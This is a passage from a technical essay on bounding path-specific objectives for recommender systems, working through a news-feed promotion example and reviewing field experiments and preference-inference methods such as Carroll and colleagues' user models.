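The threshold is this strict because users who would return under the default are worth more to the objective than the users the promotion attracts. Judged by their tastes under the default, 80% of the users it drives away would have liked the topic, compared with only 20% of those it attracts. Losing one of the former therefore costs as much as attracting four of the latter gains. If L is the share of all users whom the promotion drives away, it must attract a share of 0.2 + L to raise the return rate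 from 40% to 60%:

```
effect  =  0.2 · (0.2 + L)  −  0.8 · L   =   0.04 − 0.6 · L
```

| Users returning under the default who would also return under the candidate | p | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 75% | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 83% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.36 | +0.016 |
| 100% | 0.40 | +0.04 |

Each item has its own threshold. With the same liking rates, an item that raised the return rate only to 45% would break even if it drove away one user in sixty. Its net gain in returning users is smaller, so it would break even at a smaller loss of existing ones.

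Without independent noise terms, knowing p is not always enough to determine the sign of the effect. If p is below 0.2, the effect is negative. If p is at least 0.2 but below 0.4, the effect could be positive or negative. The designer can rule out a negative effect only if p equals its maximum of 0.4.

### Evidence about who would return

Good records of past visits can narrow the range considerably. Take the earlier even split between regulars, whose return probabilities are 0.7 under the default and 0.9 under the candidate, and occasional visitors, with 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose that the liking rates of 0.8 and 0.2 apply in both groups. We can calculate the limits within each group and then average them:

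```
regulars:               0.6  ≤  share returning under both  ≤  0.7
occasional visitors:    0    ≤  share returning under both  ≤  0.1
all users:              0.3  ≤              p               ≤  0.4
```

The effect now lies between −0.02 and +0.04. Slightly better records would determine its sign. If regulars returned with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95, and occasional visitors with 0.05 and 0.25, p would be at least 0.35 and the effect at least +0.01.

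This conclusion still depends on the noise terms being independent within each group. Without that assumption, the effect could be anywhere between −0.02 and +0.12, even with the better records. Good records can therefore save the designer from having to make a judgement about p, but the designer still has to judge whether return and liking are independent, which no experiment can test.

A trial can also provide evidence against the promotion. Suppose sports readers make up 20% of users and their return rate falls from 0.7 under the default to 0.3 under the candidate. The promotion must then drive away at least 8% of all users, which exceeds the allowable loss of one in fifteen. With independent noise terms, the effect is negative. Rising return rates in every group would not show that the effect is positive.

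A designer could instead show the same people the default one week and the candidate the next, and count how many return both times. This measures p only if each person responds to the candidate in the second week as they would have in the first. That is doubtful when the first feed may have changed their habits or tastes, and the possibility of such changes is the reason for using a path-specific objective. The designer could also ask returning users whether they would have come back without the promotion, but their answers would be guesses about a week they did not experience.

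### More than two states

A single number, p, is enough only because return has two values. Suppose instead that S counts the days a user visits in a week, from zero to seven. The unknown is then an eight-by-eight table, π, of the share of users with each combination of visit counts under the two feeds. The trial gives the row and column totals, which leaves 49 entries free to vary.

Miles and colleagues show how to find the bounds with a linear programme, which makes a weighted sum as small or as large as possible subject to linear constraints. For the news feed, it would be:

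```
minimise, then maximise:   Σ  π(s, s₀) · v(s, s₀)
                           over s and s₀

subject to:   the entries for each s  add up to  P( S = s  | A = 1 )
              the entries for each s₀ add up to  P( S = s₀ | A = 0 )
              no entry is negative
```

Here v(s, s₀) is the average number of clicks from a user who visits on s days but has the preferences that s₀ days of the default feed would have produced. If the noise terms are independent, we can obtain these values from experiments. In the two-state example, v is 0.8 for users who return under both feeds, 0.2 for those who return only under the candidate, and 0 for everyone else.

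Standard software solves such programmes, and the designer can add assumptions as further constraints. Monotonicity sets an entry to zero wherever the candidate would produce fewer visits than the default. A weaker version allows these entries to total at most 5% of all users. In the two-state example, this would put the effect between +0.01 and +0.04. The designer can vary the 5% to find where the sign becomes uncertain. Breum and colleagues used a related method, which the R package causaloptim implements, to derive formulas for the bounds rather than numerical values.

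In *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), an earlier version of their paper, Miles and colleagues calculated bounds for 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria, of whom 1,919 had started one drug combination and 4,708 another. They wanted to know how much of the difference in treatment failure arose because patients took one combination more reliably than the other. The mediator was how reliably patients took their drugs in the second six months. Side effects and reliability in the first six months were the witnesses, because the choice of drugs could affect both, and both could affect later reliability and treatment failure.

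The conclusion depended on the assumptions. Under cross-world independence, an analyst who ignored side effects would probably find a very small but statistically significant negative indirect effect. An analyst who assumed that the witnesses and the mediator did not interact would find a significant positive one, although the data suggested that they did interact. Assuming monotonicity gave an imprecise estimate that was not significant. Without cross-world independence, the bounds were wide and included zero however the analysis treated side effects.

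With independent noise terms but no further assumption about the witnesses, the 95% confidence interval around the bounds was narrower than the one around the monotonicity estimate, so bounds can be more informative than a single estimate. Independence also narrowed the results more than assumptions about the witnesses did, whereas monotonicity narrows the range more in the news-feed example. The assumption that matters most can therefore differ between populations.

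### Longer horizons

In the two-state example with independent noise terms, the width of the bounds has a simple formula:

```
width  =  (liking rate after returning − liking rate after staying away)  ×  (range of p)
       =  (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4   =   0.24
```

The liking rates are those under the default. If the system's reward comes from the first click on return, before a visit can change anyone's tastes, the two rates are equal and the bounds have zero width. If one day's visit raised the liking rate by 5 percentage points, the width would be 0.02. The bounds widen with the horizon when the effects of visits build up, so they could be much wider after a month of visits, but they could narrow again if those effects faded.

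The calculation also becomes much larger. A user who can return or stay away on each of 30 days has about a billion possible visit histories under each feed, so a complete table of pairs would have about 10¹⁸ entries. A designer has to simplify the problem, for example by assuming that only recent visits matter.

In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) calculated bounds in a multi-step model by assuming that the same probabilities and the same coupling applied in every period. In their example, a patient died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and they wanted to know the probability that she would have survived if the insurer had paid. The patient's condition is hidden and can change every six months. The model's probabilities come from medical data, which don't show how the same patient's disease would have developed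 under different care.

In this model, the probabilities for successive periods are multiplied together, so the quantity to maximise or minimise is a polynomial, although the constraints are linear. Written out literally, the problem would have had more than 10⁴¹ variables. Removing impossible combinations reduced this to 16,124. The longest calculations, with ten periods, took about two hours on average. A reformulation made it possible to approximate the bounds for as many as 100 periods.

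Haugh and Singal compared two patient histories over four to ten periods. In one, the patient had a clear scan, then no scans for some time, and then died. The probability that she would have survived was always above 0.85, and the bounds were within about 10 percentage points of each other. In the other, doctors diagnosed invasive cancer shortly before the patient died. Death so soon after treatment began was unlikely in the model, which suggests that the cancer was aggressive. The lower bound was close to zero, and the range was relatively wide.

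They then added two assumptions separately. Pathwise monotonicity, under which better care never makes a patient's outcome worse, reduced the gap for the first patient to about 1 percentage point. Counterfactual stability reduced it to about 5 percentage points. Under this second assumption, if a change of policy makes the observed outcome more likely relative to some alternative, the patient would not have had that alternative outcome under the new policy. Some simulators satisfy counterfactual stability by using a noise distribution called Gumbel-max, which gives a single answer. A gap remains because other mechanisms also satisfy it and give different answers, so choosing Gumbel-max adds a further assumption.

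These narrow results are encouraging, but they depend on medical knowledge about how cancer progresses. Recommender designers have less reason to believe that a change to a feed never makes anyone less likely to return.

### Training on a bound

A designer could train the recommender to maximise the lower bound of the objective, but this would strongly favour the default. The default's objective is exactly 0.32, while the candidate's lower bound is 0.12. With the same liking rates and independent noise terms, a candidate would have to bring back more than 85% of users, over twice as many as the default, for its lower bound to exceed 0.32. Without independence, it would have to bring back more than 88%. In the steady population, any increase in the return rate would be an improvement.

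A system trained this way would mostly repeat the default. That may be acceptable if the default is a good feed, but a designer who chose a random feed as a neutral comparison probably did not intend to show it to everyone.

The lower bound depends on return under the candidate and preferences under the default, so the system can't raise it by changing users' tastes. But the bound gives the system an unusually strong reason to bring nearly everyone back. Up to a return rate of 60%, each additional returning user adds 0.2 clicks to the bound, because in the worst case that user would have stayed away under the default. Above 60%, no such users remain, and each additional returning user adds 0.8 clicks. The system could therefore gain more by sending reminders to everyone than by improving the feed for some users.

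Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, the amount by which the chosen policy could fall short of the better feed. If the effect lies between −0.20 and +0.04, always promoting the topic could lose up to 0.20 clicks per user, while never promoting it could forgo up to 0.04. Promoting it to one user in six, chosen at random, reduces the largest possible regret to about 0.033. This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but extreme populations still strongly influence the decision, however implausible they are.

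Using the midpoint of the bounds as the estimate relies on an unstated assumption. The midpoint of −0.20 and +0.04 is −0.08, which is correct only if the promotion would drive away exactly half of the users who return under the default. The midpoint also depends on the analyst's records. With the first set of records on regulars and occasional visitors, the range is −0.02 to +0.04 and its midpoint is +0.01. A system that acted on the midpoint would start promoting the topic only because the analyst had better records.

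It's safer to use bounds to decide which items need a judgement. The designer can accept an item whose lower bound is above the default's value and reject one whose upper bound is below it. If the bounds contain the default's value, the designer can calculate the break-even point and explain why the item should fall on one side of it.

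## What experiments on real users can supply

The bounds in the last section assume that the trial's figures are known. In a real trial, researchers have to get these figures from logs and surveys within a limited number of weeks, and some are much harder to get than others.

A randomised trial gives the distribution of behaviour under each feed but does not show how any one person would respond to both, so p, the share of users who would return under both, stays unknown.

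| Figure in the news-feed example | Value | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Return rates | 0.4 and 0.6 | Visit logs |
| Clicks per user | 0.32 and 0.54 | Click logs |
| Liking rates among users who return | 0.8 and 0.9 | Their clicks, or a survey |
| Liking rate among users who stay away from the default | 0.2 | A survey outside the site |
| Share who would return under both feeds (p) | 0 to 0.4 | No experiment |
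| Independence of return under one feed and liking under the other | Assumed | No experiment |

The liking rate among users who stay away is easy to overlook. These users don't click on anything, so the site would have to reach them by email or through a survey company, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Even with independent noise terms, the path-specific effect could be anywhere from −0.32 to +0.28 if this rate is unknown; knowing it narrows the range to −0.20 to +0.04.

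### Random items in an ordinary feed

One way to learn how people respond to items is to show them some at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. For just over two weeks, the app occasionally replaced one recommended video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these random exposures across 27,285 users and records twelve kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time.

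Showing users randomly chosen videos separates their taste from the recommender's selections. In ordinary logs, someone who watches a lot of football may love it or may have been shown little else. Random videos reveal how the same person responds to items the recommender would not have picked, which helps fit a choice model, the part of a user model that describes how preferences produce choices.

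The random videos in Kuaishou's dataset don't show what a user's preferences would be under a random feed. The average user saw about 43 of them, compared with about 11,800 ordinary recommendations over a month. Kuaishou's recommender had already shaped these users' tastes and continued to do so during the experiment. A designer whose baseline is a random feed would need data on people who had seen little besides random videos for the whole horizon.

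The sample also over-represents frequent users. Gao and colleagues began with more than 200,000 users and removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left fewer than one in seven. People who use the app more see more random videos, so they were more likely to remain in the sample. This matters because how often users return is one of the things we need to measure for a path-specific objective.

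### Keeping a group on the default

A holdout group is a random set of users who keep an older or simpler version of a system while everyone else gets the new one. If that version is the designer's baseline, the holdout directly shows how preferences and return visits develop under it from the day of assignment.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about experiments on real users. These experiments typically last three days to three months, though at least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for three months or longer. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, a two-week test would capture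 only about 28% of it.

Sometimes an effect even changes direction over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. A designer who ended the experiment after a month would have concluded that clickbait increased return visits.

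Most participants thought such reversals were rare. An analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring about the first two months, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce. Teams also tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so long experiments aren't a representative sample. Nearly all of this evidence concerns activity and revenue, and a stable effect on visits could coexist with a large change in what people like.

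The treatment also rarely stays the same during a long experiment. Engineers keep updating the new version, and a recommender that learns from data changes even if nobody edits it. After a year, the comparison measures the effect of a sequence of systems, and a designer may not be able to isolate the effect of one particular feed.

Randomising users when they register gives a baseline with a clear starting point, because this recommender has not yet affected them. But new users arrive with tastes that other recommenders may have shaped, and they may differ from people who joined five years ago. Sigerson and colleagues list the arrival of new users among the reasons an experimental sample can differ from the long-term population. Short experiments on existing users have the opposite bias, because they include too many heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

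New users' early behaviour can also be a poor guide to their later behaviour, because clicks made out of curiosity or confusion in the first days of any feed can be mistaken for interest. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on the msn.com home page in which users clicked a changed mail button until they learned that it no longer did what they expected.

### Giving both groups the same feed afterwards

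While a holdout is running, the two groups see different feeds, and the users themselves may also differ because of what they saw before. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated these differences when it studied whether people learn to ignore search advertisements.

One method adds a post-period, in which both groups get the same treatment after months of different ones. Any remaining difference in behaviour must then come from the earlier treatments. The drawback is that experimenters get no results until those treatments have ended.

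Their second method gives results along the way. One group sees the new version, B, every day. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool of users who normally see the old version, A, and shows them B for that day only:

```
long-running group:    B in the past,  B today
daily group:           A in the past,  B today
difference in clicks:  the change in users caused by past exposure to B
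```

Of these designs, the daily group comes closest to R(a, Z(a₀)). Its members formed their habits under the default and see the candidate today. No cross-world assumption is necessary, because someone can actually use the default for months and then the candidate for a day. However, whether these people visit today also depends on their history with the default, so the design leaves out the candidate's longer-term effect on return, which the path-specific objective is meant to reward.

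Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Treatments usually lasted about three months. In all ten cases, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate. The effects on smartphone users were strong enough that Google cut the number of advertisements on smartphones by about half over two years. This is good evidence that a system can cause changes in its users' behaviour that outlast the exposure, although learning to ignore advertisements is quite different from changing one's political views.

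The measurements are averages over whole groups, so they would show no change if half the users became more willing to click and the other half equally less willing. Google also identified users by cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, so it could no longer follow people who deleted theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted how behaviour changed and has no obvious connection with deleting cookies.

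A post-period in the news-feed example shows what this method can and can't contribute. Suppose the site ends the promotion after a week and shows everyone the same posts. Among users who returned during the week, 90% of the candidate group and 80% of the default group like the topic. Since 60% of users return under the candidate, the change in tastes is worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 clicks per user. A developer might subtract this from the total effect:

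```
0.22 − 0.06  =  +0.16
```

Given independent noise terms, this is the single-cut value from the section on substitute quantities. It differs from the effect with the influence on preferences removed because it still counts people who like the topic only because the promotion brought them back. No comparison of returning users can show who these people are.

Post-periods are harder to interpret when the feed is personalised. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a large Chinese video platform in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The paper compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

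Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting difference mainly to a change in the recommender. In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, learned from their response to the campaign, and kept showing them more celebrity content. The logic of a post-period would treat the difference as a measure of change in the users, even though their tastes might not have changed.

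The size of the effect calls for some caution because the platform boosted at most one video per person, and only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Regardless of this result, two groups given the same recommender can see different feeds if it uses their histories. To measure a change in the users alone, an experimenter would have to show both groups the same items or prevent the recommender from using what each person did during the treatment.

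### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

If influence faded as soon as exposure ended, a developer could observe uninfluenced users by turning the recommender off. The usual replacement is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users such a feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties did not change significantly.

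*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that kept the algorithm but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The cut had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including feelings about political opponents and belief in false claims.

These results could mean that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes, or that they do but the effect remains after the algorithm is gone. Both experiments would give the same result in either case, because they changed the feeds of people who had already used the algorithm.

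In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study, so assignment to the algorithmic feed switched the algorithm on for them. For the rest, assignment to the chronological feed switched it off.

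| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Share of followed accounts run by conservative activists | +0.18 | No significant change |

Switching the algorithm on made users' views more conservative, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but switching it off did not make them less conservative. A small sample doesn't explain this difference, because the comparison for switching off included about three times as many people as the one for switching on. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

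Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning the algorithm off would leave part of its influence in the feed, because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. After seven weeks with the algorithm, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched to it.

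If a designer chooses "a chronological feed from today" as the baseline, the old algorithm will already have influenced that feed, so the designer also has to specify which accounts the hypothetical user follows. An obvious choice is the list from before the algorithm had any effect, but many platforms will have no such list for people who have used the algorithm since they joined.

An important weakness in the evidence for asymmetry is that people had chosen their original feed themselves, and the experiment randomly assigned only the new one. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and they may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control. Reweighting the groups to match on demographic characteristics left the results much the same, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits. A cleaner experiment would introduce the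 algorithm to a random group of people and later remove it for a random half of them.

The study shows that an algorithm may have shaped people's attitudes even if those attitudes don't change when people leave it, so the earlier null results don't rule out such influence. For the same reason, a user whose recommender was switched off yesterday can't stand in for one it never influenced.

### Automated accounts

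Experimenters can put a program, but not a person, through two different histories. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) gave several automated accounts the same history and then had them behave differently.

One study used 125 viewing histories from a panel of real people, with extra weight on heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always choosing the first video in the sidebar. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers.

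Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the copied history came from someone who was using YouTube with its recommendations, so it does not show what that person would have watched without them. The other accounts show what happens if someone stops choosing and accepts whatever the recommender offers next, whereas an uninfluenced user would still choose, but without the recommender.

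A program also has no tastes that a video could change. If the recommender had made the real person more partisan over the previous year, that influence would appear in the copied history and count as the person's own preference.

The accounts can measure well how the recommender responds to a viewing history. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. So even someone whose interests had completely changed would keep receiving some recommendations based on their old ones. A simulator of the baseline has to include this lingering effect of past viewing.

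### Survey answers as measures of preference

Clicks depend on what the system offers, so experiments that study changes in people usually rely on surveys. The result can depend on which questions are included. In the X experiment, views on current events changed but party loyalty did not, so a survey limited to party loyalty would have shown no political effect.

The timing of the questions also matters. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), people reported how they felt about their own political group and its opponents after each post. Posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm left them feeling warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. Their answers record an immediate reaction, which may fade within minutes. Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes over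 weeks and months, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In a more recent experiment, researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts for 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 election campaign, without the platform's cooperation. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that reducing the visibility of hostile and antidemocratic posts changed how participants felt about their political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a feed can change even these relatively fixed feelings. The extension targeted one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may offset each other.

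Survey errors also affect the path-specific objective. Suppose one user in ten gives the wrong answer about whether they like the promoted topic. The liking rates under the default would then appear to be 0.74 and 0.26 instead of 0.8 and 0.2:

```
apparent objective for the candidate:  0.74 · p + 0.26 · (0.6 − p)  =  0.156 + 0.48 · p
apparent objective for the default:    0.4 · 0.74                   =  0.296
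apparent break-even point:             p  =  0.29
```

The true break-even point is one third. With the survey's figures, the promotion would seem acceptable even if it drove away a quarter of the users who return under the default, but the actual limit is one in six. Random errors of this kind make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the survey understates how much is lost when people who already like the topic leave.

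Some participants also drop out of surveys. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. Gauthier and colleagues found that this small difference did not explain their results, but the difference could be much larger in a longer study of people who had stopped using a service.

### Other users and creators

The notation R(a) assumes that a user's clicks depend only on what the system shows that user. This is often false on a social platform. People talk to one another and write posts for one another, so what the system shows one user can affect another user's clicks, which statisticians call *interference*.

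The chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues studied contained posts by people still writing for an audience reached through the algorithm. An experiment of this kind misses any effect that ranking has on what people produce, as the 2025 study of post-by-post reactions points out. Similarly, Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that divides users into groups can't measure how advertisers respond, since each advertiser deals with both groups.

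The candidate feed can also affect the control group through the recommender. If one model learns from everybody's clicks, clicks on the candidate feed influence what the model recommends to the control group. Training a separate model for each group avoids this, but Sigerson and colleagues note that separating the data can make the experiment differ from what happens after launch.

Interference affects the definition of the uninfluenced user as well as the measurement. Suppose the news site promotes the topic to everyone except a small holdout group, and its writers respond by covering it more. A reader in the holdout still gets the usual selection, but that selection now includes more posts on the topic, and her friends bring it up more often. Her tastes are those she would have if she alone were on the default. If the designer meant a world in which nobody saw the promotion, the holdout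 is the wrong baseline, and making it larger only partly helps. The site could keep an entire country on the default, which would prevent most of the influence that passes between friends, but writers with readers in several countries would still respond to the promotion elsewhere.

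## Learning a model of hidden preferences from logged behaviour

Surveys and long experiments reach few users, and a platform can't run one for every feed it might deploy. But it has plenty of logs of what it showed people and what they chose. A developer can use these logs to train a user model, which simulates how people choose and how their preferences change, and then use the model to estimate how preferences would develop under the baseline. However, the developer has to infer preferences from the logged choices, and quite different preferences can lead to the same choices.

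### Two explanations for the same clicks

In the news-feed example, 80% of returning users clicked on the topic under the default and 90% under the candidate. The example treated these figures as liking rates because it assumed that returning users click if they like the topic and not otherwise. That assumption is a choice model. A different choice model, combined with different preference dynamics, explains the same clicks:

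```
                      returning users who like it    of those, share who click    clicks per returning user
                      default    candidate           default    candidate         default    candidate
Tastes change:        80%        90%                 all        all               0.8        0.9
Visibility changes:   90%        90%                 8 in 9     all               0.8        0.9
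```

In the first line, the promotion makes more people like the topic. In the second, returning users like the topic equally under both feeds, but the promotion puts the posts where users notice them. Both lines predict the same clicks under each feed, so a larger log would not help tell the two apart.

The path-specific objective differs between the two, because a system may take credit for making posts easier to find but not for changing tastes. With the other figures unchanged, and p again the share of users who would return under both feeds:

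```
tastes change:        0.8 · p + 0.2 · (0.6 − p)  =  0.12 + 0.6 · p
visibility changes:   0.9 · p + 0.2 · (0.6 − p)  =  0.12 + 0.7 · p
```

In the steady population, where p is 0.4, the effect is +0.04 if tastes change and +0.08 if visibility changes. If tastes change, the effect would become negative once the promotion drove away more than one in six of the default's returning users. If visibility changes, the promotion could drive away more than a quarter of them before that happened. Returning users' clicks can't show which explanation is right, but a survey of those users might.

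### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, even by an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer cannot rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

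One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

```
The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.
```

Each of these explanations takes little more space to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic account would have to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such an account is therefore longer. But they prove that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's wants from their opposites.

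They conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The theorem shows that a developer has to get the choice model from somewhere other than the logs. It doesn't show that a sensible choice model will mislead the developer, because it allows any planner, however strange. The person's wants stay fixed in the theorem, but a recommender user's preferences can change, which gives the developer an extra unknown.

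### Assuming how people choose and learning the rest

Carroll and colleagues, whose simulated users appeared in earlier sections, assume a choice model and learn from logs how preferences change. Each user has an internal state, made up of their current preferences and anything else that affects later behaviour. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a *slate*, and the user chooses one item. The slate also affects the user's next internal state. The log records only slates and choices.

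```
internal state, slate   -->  next internal state     unknown
preferences, slate      -->  choice                  assumed
```

For the second line, they use a conditional logit model:

```
P( user chooses x )   is proportional to   (share of x in the slate) · exp( β · match )
```

Here "match" measures how well item x fits the user's preferences, and β measures how consistently the user follows them. The user picks items in proportion to how common they are in the slate if β is zero, and nearly always picks the best match if β is large. In the simulation, β depends on the preferences themselves and ranges from 1 at one peak to 4 at another.

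Carroll and colleagues did not try to learn the choice model too. The Baum–Welch algorithm can learn both how a hidden state changes and how it produces observations, but they say it requires linear dynamics and a known number of dimensions for the hidden state, and they expect neither with real people. A developer could predict only behaviour, without a choice model, but would then have no preferences to substitute into the path-specific objective. Carroll and colleagues consider assuming only the choice model an improvement on the earlier work they knew of on preference shifts, which had assumed the entire dynamics.

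Their neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a belief, meaning a probability distribution, about the user's next preferences. Nobody tells the network what the preferences really are. The choice model converts the belief into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network to make the choices in the log more probable:

```
P( choice | slate, history )  =  Σ  P( choice | preferences, slate ) · P( preferences | history )
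                                 over          choice model                     network
                                 preferences
```

To predict the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues give the network a user's history and let the new recommender choose a slate. They simulate the user's choice, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. They average many simulated futures to forecast the user's preferences at each later step. These futures contain histories that no logged user had, so the network has to generalise. Carroll and colleagues expect it to generalise better if the logs come from many different recommenders.

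### Working back to initial preferences

A forecast that starts from today's user can't remove influence that has already happened. A developer who wants a baseline that starts when the user joined needs to know what the user would prefer now if a different recommender had served them from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues divide this problem between two more networks.

The first network takes a user's slates and choices after the first step and estimates a probability distribution over the user's initial preferences. Training adjusts this distribution so that the choice model predicts the first choice well. Bayes' rule then combines the distribution with the evidence from the first choice.

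The second network starts from the estimated initial preferences and predicts how they develop. During training, it learns to reproduce the choices the same user made with the recommender in the log. The developer then gives it slates from a different recommender and treats the preferences it predicts as the counterfactual.

No log contains a true counterfactual, so the second network learns from other users who saw other slates. This is valid only if those users were otherwise comparable. This condition holds in Carroll and colleagues' set-up, because the old recommender chose slates using only past slates and choices, which the network can also use. A real recommender might also use a person's location or their friends' activity. Without this information, the network could attribute a difference between users to the slates.

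The first network estimates a user's initial preferences but not the rest of their internal state, which in the simulation includes what they expect future slates to contain. This estimate is also the only information carried over from the user's real history to the counterfactual one. If an election later in the log made someone more interested in politics, it would probably have done so under the other recommender too, but the second network does not account for it.

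A model of return visits built in this way would assume that, given a person's initial preferences, their return under one feed is unrelated to their return under the other. This is a version of the response-independence assumption discussed earlier. Knowing the true dynamics would not remove the assumption, since Carroll and colleagues' exact calculation also infers the initial state from the log and then simulates forward without reusing the later noise.

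### Tests on simulated users

Nobody can check estimated preferences against real people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Their dataset contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of the trajectories, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise.

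The network predicted users' next preferences and choices almost as well as exact inference, which uses the simulator's true rules for how preferences change. No method can do better than exact inference on average.

Carroll and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict the natural preference shifts under a random recommender. They generated 1,000 trajectories with the network and compared them with 1,000 users from the true simulator. Preferences developed similarly in the two sets. They present this as a prediction about a recommender that was not in the training data.

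The test was fairly easy, however. The random recommender always shows the even mix, and half of the training trajectories came from a recommender that already showed that mix 80% of the time. If that recommender chose each slate independently, about one in nine of those trajectories would have contained only even mixes. The test also compared whole populations and gave the network no individual histories, so errors about individuals could have cancelled out.

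The backward network's estimates of initial preferences were also about as good as exact inference. The second network had the harder task of predicting how particular users' preferences would have developed under the random recommender, and it did somewhat worse than the networks in the other tests. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because the estimates of initial preferences were approximate and the recommender differed from the one in training. The second network's test is the closest of them all to what a path-specific objective needs.

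These results are encouraging about what a network can learn from slates and choices alone, but the simulated users changed their preferences by a fairly simple rule. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on their beliefs about the world as well, and say that capturing this might require much more data and more varied data.

### When a wrong choice model goes unnoticed

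Carroll and colleagues also trained the network with a deliberately wrong choice model. They kept the logit form but changed how consistently users choose at different preferences. With this moderate misspecification, the network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference. Larger errors in the choice model gave worse results.

Validation loss, the error in predicting choices on the validation data, also rose as the choice model became more wrong. A developer can calculate it without knowing anyone's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues suggest using it to compare possible choice models. But in general it can miss serious errors.

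Suppose a user always prefers politics to sport but is a little careless, and picks politics 70% of the time. The developer doesn't know this and has to assume how often people pick the topic they prefer:

| Assumed rate of picking the preferred topic | Belief that predicts best | Predicted share of politics | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Certainly prefers politics | 60% | Higher |
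| 70% (correct) | Certainly prefers politics | 70% | Lowest |
| 90% | 75% likely to prefer politics | 70% | Lowest |

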